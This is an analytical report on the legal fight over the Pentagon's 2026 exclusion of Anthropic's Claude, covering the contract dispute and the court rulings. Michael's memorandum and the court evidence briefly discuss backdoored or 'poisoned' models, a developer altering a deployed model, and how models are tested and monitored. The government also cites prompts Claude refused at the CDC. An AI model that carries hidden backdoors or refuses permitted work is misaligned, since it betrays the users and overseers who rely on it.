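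Anthropic then backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. No other major AI lab supported it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The chip designer Nvidia opposed this and accused the company of trying to "manipulate regulators", according to Fortune. The issue later put Anthropic at odds with President Trump as well. In January 2026, as Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*).

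David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the administration's best-known criticism of Anthropic. On 14 October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has got its regulators to serve its own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for most of a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

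Part of this argument holds even if Anthropic sincerely believes its warnings. If many states write different rules, a company with billions in revenue can hire people to follow them all, but a start-up with ten employees cannot. Sacks also thought a patchwork of laws would slow the United States in a race with China, the only other country he thought could win. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained that safety groups were using their influence in one state to make rules for the whole country. A California law does have roughly that effect, because most of the leading American developers are based there.

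Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect start-ups. He too preferred a single federal standard, but he did not want to wait for Congress to write one. He thought selling chips to China endangered the American lead more than one state law did. The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was using SB 53 against small competitors, but a weaker answer to the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since other states could pass laws without any exemption.

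Sacks denied that the administration was targeting the company and noted that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). These posts were criticism, which officials may lawfully publish. The reasons the Pentagon later gave for excluding Anthropic concerned the contract dispute, not state laws or chips.

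### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, with a more permissive usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

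In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept the "all lawful uses" term, which lets the Pentagon use an AI supplier's model for anything the law allows. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

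Anthropic had different reasons for each. On surveillance, it thought the law was out of date. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An analyst could do little with this scattered data, but AI could assemble it into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. A promise to follow the law would therefore not prevent the surveillance Anthropic was worried about.

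Amodei objected to using current AI in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved because, he said, it was not reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable, but the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in how the military used its product. It did not need to argue that Claude was ready to run such weapons, or that the Pentagon planned any mass surveillance. A senior official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting what troops could lawfully do with an important tool. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and an officer who also had to work out what a company meant by "mass surveillance" would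 be applying a second set of rules that no voter had approved.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. He also banned models with "ideological 'tuning'", repeating a complaint from Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI".

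The memorandum is useful evidence for the government because it applied the same clause to every supplier, whatever the supplier had said publicly about AI safety, and did not name Anthropic. But Hegseth signed it after his department had been arguing with Anthropic about that clause for weeks, so he could have foreseen that Anthropic would object.

The private talks stayed polite. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December. Amodei wrote in January that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

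Both sides were less restrained in public. Amodei published an essay on AI and democracy in January and discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons with *The New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said that his department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". On 16 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a source who said that senior defence officials had long been frustrated with the company and had "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight". One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the account is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later complaint that Anthropic was the side using the press.

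### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said that he had many other vendors, that none of them had ever raised such concerns, and that none would hold a veto over his department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anybody might tamper with it.

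He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that the company was a security risk and the other that its product was essential to security. Officials could reply that a supplier can be both, and that a military should worry about depending on an unreliable one. That is a reason to find another supplier quickly, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon would force a company to hand over software that it thought the company might sabotage.

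The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline, but Anthropic said it "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose other contractors, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. His announcement both rejected the contract term and criticised the government's position. The penalties came the next day, so their timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked them.

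### Three government actions

President Trump acted first, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline. In a post on Truth Social, he directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and said that the government would not do business with the company again. The Pentagon and other agencies that already used its products would have six months to phase them out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. Apart from this warning to Anthropic, his directive did not tell private companies to do anything.

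Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He also declared that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with the company. Read literally, this covered work unrelated to defence, so a firm that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. Hegseth still told Anthropic to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

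The Pentagon then issued the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes. The designation under Section 3252, the Pentagon's own exclusion statute, barred Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. In a letter that Anthropic received on 4 March, Hegseth said that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The exclusion took effect immediately, with no end date, and Anthropic had thirty days to appeal. The other designation was under Section 4713, the statute at issue in the Washington case.

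| Action | Whom it bound | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| President's directive, 27 February | Federal agencies | Stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some agencies |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | The Pentagon and every company doing business with the military | Begin the designation; end all commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Formal designations, 3 March | Pentagon buyers and contractors working on the systems covered | Keep Anthropic's products out of those systems |

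The formal designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Section 3252 gave him no power over civilian agencies or contractors' other business. But on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

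### Emil Michael's memorandum

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He began by arguing that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Because outsiders cannot see how a model arrives at its answers, he wrote, the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also feared "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

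The fear of interference during an operation had weak support. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

A developer could still tamper with a model before delivering it. On a podcast in March, Michael worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026). This concern is more serious because testers can miss a deliberately hidden flaw. But it applies to every company that sells such models, and the government later conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than the others.

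That left trust as the reason for excluding Anthropic in particular. Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations from a manageable business matter to "an unacceptable national security threat". He said it rose when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when the company claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". According to Michael, Anthropic then used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its leaders questioned the use of their technology during active military operations.

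Michael later explained what he meant by an approval role. He said Anthropic's representatives had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but officials understandably disliked the idea of an officer phoning a private company in an emergency. But the arrangement covered exceptions to two prohibited uses, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for a say in any other operation.

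The complaint about active operations came from a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The Pentagon did not say whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, Claude's ability to do the job, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and before the penalties Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection.

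Michael's complaint about the press creates a different problem for the government, because in it he gave speech as a reason for the penalty. The best defence is that a buyer learns something about a supplier from how it negotiates, and a company that discloses confidential talks to the press may be a poor partner for classified work.

On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." He seems unlikely to have seriously feared sabotage from a company he was about to sign a contract with. The email makes more sense if the Pentagon was using the designation as leverage to get the clause it wanted. That would be a poor security reason for the designation, but it would not be retaliation for speech either, so the email weakens the Pentagon's stated rationale more than it supports Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

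The same day, a news site published a message that Amodei had sent to employees on 27 February. In it, he said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. He soon apologised, saying he had written the message within hours of the two directives and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to The American Bazaar. The government's lawyers have cited the message in court. It is unlikely to have influenced the designation, because Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the message became public.

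### Agencies and contractors

Civilian agencies began obeying the President within hours, on a Friday evening. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform and said it rejected "attempts to politicize" national security work. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. A State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", citing the President. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. By the following week the Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security had also cut off access, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Most of these offices had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, and none had been a party to the contract dispute.

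Military contractors had to decide how literally to take Hegseth, and many chose to be cautious. Harstrick, an investor whose companies hold large defence contracts, told Capital Brief that those companies were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements" and were replacing Claude. Reuters reported that Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, was expected to do the same. Trade associations said their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

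After its lawyers studied the formal designation, Microsoft said it could keep offering Claude to all its customers except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. That reading matched the statute but not Hegseth's post. A small supplier that depended on one Pentagon contract had much more to lose than Microsoft if an official disagreed with its reading of the rules, even if that reading was correct.

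### The rivals' agreements and the end of Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic's competitors were already gaining military business. GenAI.mil had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and in January Hegseth announced that the military would also use Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Annett and Giordano described plans to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer" but not the constraints Anthropic had sought. In his leaked message, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater".

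These agreements support the government's claim that it wanted the same terms from every company and worked with those that accepted them. They are weaker evidence of how it treats companies that refuse. If another developer had refused the clause without publicity, its treatment would help show whether the government penalized Anthropic for refusing or for speaking publicly. But according to Hegseth, no other vendor had raised the issue.

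Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth had allowed. In early March the military was still using it in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Lin's preliminary injunction later that month did not stop the effort to replace Claude. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

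The six-month period in Hegseth's directive ended on 27 August, and the chief information officer's 180-day period ended on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven, the military's main system for analysing battlefield data, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he also called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. That concern might well lead a sensible buyer to add other suppliers alongside Anthropic, but it would not be a reason to ban the company.

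The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September, when the transfer was nearly complete. By early October the Pentagon was saying it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

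## Why did the San Francisco court rule for Anthropic?

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March 2026, six days after Hegseth signed the designations. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company twice, granting a preliminary injunction on 26 March and summary judgment on most of its claims on 27 August. Both times, her main reason was that she thought officials had responded to Anthropic's public criticism of them by going well beyond changing suppliers.

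The government had five months between the rulings to strengthen its evidence, but its lawyers dropped their claim about the main technical risk the Pentagon had cited in March. The second ruling therefore rests largely on undisputed facts.

### Speech about a contract

The government's first argument was that the case involved no speech, because Anthropic had refused a contract term and a contracting position is conduct. In her March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin left open whether the First Amendment protects private bargaining, because Anthropic had also explained its position publicly in Amodei's January essay and his statement of 26 February.

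In August she also held that Anthropic's private statements to the Pentagon about its limits and its reasons for them were protected speech. She relied on *Janus*, the Supreme Court's decision about union bargaining. She still did not say that a refusal alone is speech, so a company that crossed out a clause without explanation would get little help from either ruling.

The government did not dispute that measures this severe would deter an ordinary speaker, so most of the argument was about motive.

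### The evidence of motive

Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took as a complaint about public pressure. Hegseth's post also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". The private talks, by contrast, had been polite, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

Lin's reading is open to challenge. In the same sentence, Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service", and Hegseth wrote that it wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations. Both phrases describe the contract dispute. Trump and Hegseth were probably attacking both the company's refusal and its rhetoric. That is enough to make speech a substantial motive, but it makes the same-decision defence stronger than it would be under Lin's reading.

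Emil Michael's memorandum is better evidence for Anthropic, because he wrote it to justify the designation. He complained about the company's hostility in the press and wrote that it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW," which he gave as a reason to distrust it. Lin also found it significant that officials announced the penalties on social media before the formal process had begun. She saw little purpose in that except to make a public example of a critic.

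### Why the same-decision defence failed

The government now had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. In March its lawyers argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had agreed to the term. Lin replied that this was the wrong comparison. The lawyers had imagined that Anthropic accepted the term, but the defence requires a judge to assume that it still refused.

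By the summer, the government's lawyers had improved their argument. They said the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had made no public statements. They pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without being penalised, and that officials acted only after the company refused to drop its limits. They added that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public.

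Lin gave several answers, some stronger than others. In one, she relied on the government's statement in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that the company would have been penalized even if it had signed the contract, and concluded that its refusal could not explain the penalties. She probably read too much into the filing. The Pentagon could believe that no contract would rule out tampering and still think that a supplier's refusal made tampering more likely.

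Lin's answer about the history is more convincing. Anthropic's limits had been in force throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, while officials praised the company. Lin put this period at two years, which is too long, since her March opinion dates the agencies' first use of Claude to November 2024. But nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until February 2026, after the press had reported the dispute. The government's lawyers found an earlier email in which Michael wrote about "trust", but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

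Lin also rejected the argument about continued negotiations. In her view, Michael was privately exchanging contract drafts with Amodei while Hegseth was threatening the company during a public argument. She thought officials might well have punished Anthropic publicly and then quietly signed a deal, which would still be retaliation.

Hegseth's ultimatum is harder to fit into this account because, on its face, it was about a contract term rather than Amodei's interviews. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and the company could have avoided the threat by signing. Lin treated the ultimatum mainly as the first sign of a risk that nobody had raised before the publicity.

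The judge's best response, in the March opinion, was that a contracting impasse alone would presumably have led the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Nothing in the evidence explained why an impasse would lead to a government-wide ban and an order to private companies. Because the government had the burden of proof, that gap counted against it. A judge who gave the ultimatum more weight could reasonably have found the question closer.

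### Customer or sovereign

The government also asked the court to apply the more lenient Pickering balancing test. Lin refused because the measures went far beyond ending or declining to award a contract. She added that officials who make a public example of one company are trying to influence how others behave, which is closer to regulating an industry than to buying software.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer made the court's decision easier by conceding that the lenient test does not cover actions outside contractual relationships. He also accepted that the court should consider the three measures together, which may have weakened the government's case. Considered alone, the Section 3252 designation looks much more like a purchasing decision than Hegseth's order to contractors does, because it restricted who could supply certain military systems.

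Lin applied the Pickering balancing test anyway, in case a higher court disagreed with her. The government argued that a company's objections to its own contract are not a matter of public concern. Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on government use of the most advanced AI, not the details of a "single contract".

The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon had lost confidence in Anthropic because of its usage limits, its questioning of the Pentagon's position, the prompts that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an executive's remark about a military operation. They argued that a supplier the Pentagon could not trust might tamper with a weapons system. Lin accepted that national security is a weighty interest, but found the measures far too broad to serve it. Banning Claude at agencies with no national security role would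 not make a weapons system safer.

She also doubted that officials believed in the danger, partly because of Michael's email about being close to a deal. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a suspected saboteur. Its interest in Mythos is weaker evidence of officials' disbelief than Michael's email, though, because a government may use a tool from a supplier it distrusts if the tool is useful enough, and officials may have changed their minds by April.

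The government could still cite the Ninth Circuit's recent decision against the federal employees' unions, in which a national security reason outweighed hostile remarks. Lin found that case different because the remarks were made outside the executive order, whereas Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the directives themselves.

### What Anthropic can do to a delivered model

Several of Lin's other findings depend on the undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has it. The Pentagon runs Claude on classified cloud systems that are cut off from outside networks and operated by other contractors. Anthropic cannot read what military users type. The government version includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything.

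When the Pentagon and its cloud providers test a replacement model, they give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. The Pentagon tested new versions extensively before deploying them in June and November 2025.

The government's account of the danger changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic then filed declarations describing the system. Michael's next declaration, a week after his 17 March one, discussed only the risk from new versions. At the hearing that day, the government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change a deployed model without the Pentagon's consent. By the summer, the government said real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

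The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might poison a model before delivering it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such tampering, and that it did not claim its audit of Anthropic's software had found any. Her finding rests on the evidence in this lawsuit, so a court with better technical evidence might reach a different view.

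### Notice and the "stigma-plus" rule

Lin's second constitutional ground was the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which generally entitles people and companies to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives them of liberty or property. Damage to reputation alone does not usually trigger this protection. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, a company must show that the government damaged its reputation and also took away something it had a legal right to.

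The D.C. Circuit had applied this rule nine days before Lin's August ruling, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", which made it ineligible for certain contracts. The judges held that before listing Hesai, the Pentagon should have notified it, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing, unless there was a particular need for haste.

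The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no principled reason to treat Anthropic differently. The designation associated the company with sabotage by an adversary. The measures also took away its right to be considered for government work on the same terms as everyone else. That right is separate from any right to a particular contract, so it did not matter that the Pentagon had no duty to keep buying Claude.

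The government replied that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards or go to court, and that Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. Lin accepted that officials may sometimes have to act before giving notice, for instance to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. It also filed its whole record on the court's public docket, so secrecy was no reason to withhold notice. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Earlier notice might have changed the result, because the company could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

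### The meaning of "adversary"

Lin also ruled that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers under federal statutes. The easiest part to decide was Hegseth's order that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that he knew of no statute that authorised the order and that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The lawyer answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it.

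The government still refused to accept a court order against it. Its lawyers argued that the court should assume Hegseth had not meant to order anything beyond his authority. Lin replied that Hegseth had called the decision final and effective immediately. The Pentagon could also enforce the decision without announcing it, by denying new contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic.

The formal designation relied on Section 3252, a power Congress created because it feared that a global technology industry would expose military networks to counterfeit parts and malicious code. Congress defined the risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. In 2012, the Pentagon's own instructions attributed the threat to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

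Michael had written that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictive terms would give it "an operational veto". Lin disagreed because Congress was describing covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly, which gave the customer a chance to go elsewhere.

In court, the government argued that Anthropic's public hostility and its questions about military use showed that it might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Judges usually defer to the military on such predictions, but Judge Lin said that even the greatest deference required some basis for suspecting a covert act, and she found none in a supplier's open disagreement. If difficult negotiations were enough, the secretary could label almost any stubborn supplier an adversary, and Congress's limits on that power would mean very little.

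Both rulings leave open the possibility that an American company could be an adversary. In March Lin assumed, without deciding, that one could. The Pentagon may therefore still be able to designate a domestic supplier if it has evidence of secret tampering.

The government also pointed out that ending the Pentagon's direct purchases from Anthropic would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. Lin responded that ordinary rules restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies. That only partly answers the problem, because the rule she quoted covers subcontracts above $45,000 and exempts off-the-shelf products. Her observation that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem was stronger, because courts generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted.

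### Missed steps and changing reasons

Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a company without the usual hearing, but Congress required other safeguards instead. The secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Hegseth wrote that no such measure was available, but nobody had recorded considering any, including the obvious one, which was to stop buying Claude. His six identical notices to Congress did not discuss alternatives either.

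The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025. But he did not say the regulation had changed, and the assessment is a better safeguard when its author has no stake in the negotiations.

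The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that Congress might have intervened if he had briefed it properly.

Finally, Lin found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without a reasoned basis. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court had rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had decided. Lin saw a similar mismatch. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael's analysis followed on Monday and the formal designation on Tuesday.

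The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an official may begin with a preferred outcome. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. The only earlier document supporting Anthropic's designation was an outside vendor's background report, dated two days after the ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that the Pentagon later cited.

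### What Anthropic won and lost

| Claim | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Retaliation for protected speech | Won, except against four bodies that took no part |
| Denial of due process | Won, with the same exceptions |
| Unlawful designation and order to contractors | Won against Hegseth and the Pentagon |
| Unlawful agency orders to stop using Claude | Won against the Pentagon and eight other agencies; lost against the rest |
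| Breach of the separation of powers by the President | Lost |

The eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, described their orders as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this because they had said at the time that they were carrying out the President's directive. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, won on this claim because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision. Anthropic conceded that the remaining four, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had not participated.

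In its separation-of-powers claim, Anthropic argued that no statute or constitutional power allowed the President to order every agency to stop using one company's products. Lin held that the company had not proved this, because it had only cited a few procurement statutes in passing. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a President could give the same order for a lawful reason.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin declared the measures unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She also cancelled the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's order to contractors and the agencies' orders. The injunction binds agencies and officials but not the President, whom Anthropic had not sued.

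The government had asked the judge to send the designation back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit had done for Hesai. She refused because the errors in Hesai's case were only procedural, while Anthropic's designation also failed to meet the statute's definition. Her preliminary injunction had also been in effect for five months, and the government had not shown that it caused any harm. Anthropic had reported in March that three deals totaling more than $180 million had collapsed within days of the announcements. The government did not dispute that the company could not recover such losses from it.

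Like the preliminary injunction, the August order leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. Lin also had no power over the separate exclusion under Section 4713, which Anthropic (2026) said in its Washington brief rested on "a different statutory authority". The San Francisco victory therefore protected the company's sales to the military much less than its business with civilian agencies and its contractors' unrelated work.

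### The appeal

The government appealed against the preliminary injunction on 2 April (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026) but did not ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency suspension. Three weeks later it asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the Washington case, which raised overlapping questions, and the court agreed. But Lin refused to pause the proceedings in her own court (Law360, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*, 2026), so she reached a final judgment before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

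The Ninth Circuit told the government to file, within 21 days of the Washington case being resolved, a motion about what should happen next. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September counts as the resolution, that period ended on 16 October. If Anthropic's request for rehearing en banc postpones the resolution, the period has not yet begun. In October, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the appeal as open.

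That appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, which the August judgment has replaced. To overturn the judgment, the government would need to appeal it separately, normally within sixty days. The Clearinghouse's account of 19 October, a week before the deadline, mentions no such appeal.

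## Why did the Washington appeals court rule for the Pentagon?

On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one (192 F.4th 537). The majority read Section 4713 to cover a supplier that openly restricts its own product, and thought Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, rather than because of its advocacy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented.

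### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress sends challenges under the two statutes to different courts. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the exclusion. The challenge to the Section 3252 designation had to go to an ordinary federal trial court, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

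The two laws overlap a great deal. Both let officials keep a supplier out of government systems and require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But they differ in several ways that affected the result.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any federal agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
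| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products and the data on them |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance hearing | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |

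Although Section 4713 can apply across the government, the Pentagon used it only for its own contracts. The exclusion therefore kept Claude out of anything the Pentagon bought, including products supplied by other contractors, but did not apply to contractors' civilian business. It was much narrower than Hegseth's order of 27 February, which the D.C. Circuit did not have to consider.

### The April order

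Two days after filing its petition, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The court refused on 8 April in an unsigned four-page order. The judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and sped up the case for that reason, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026). But they considered the harm mostly financial and gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during a war.

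The court also found that Anthropic had not shown that the dispute chilled its speech while the case was under way, according to MeriTalk. A company can win a retaliation claim without having fallen silent, but evidence that Anthropic had held something back would have helped it show that it needed urgent protection. The finding concerned only Anthropic, so it leaves open whether other companies had become more careful.

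Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, exaggerated when he called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post that Fox News quoted in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The court had left the exclusion in place for a few months without deciding whether it was lawful, and Henderson, who sat on the panel that issued the order, later voted to strike the exclusion down.

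The order described Anthropic's refusal of contract terms as the "impetus" for the exclusion, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This hints at how the majority saw the facts. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth's decision about supply risk. They suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of its supplier might be enough to justify the decision, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

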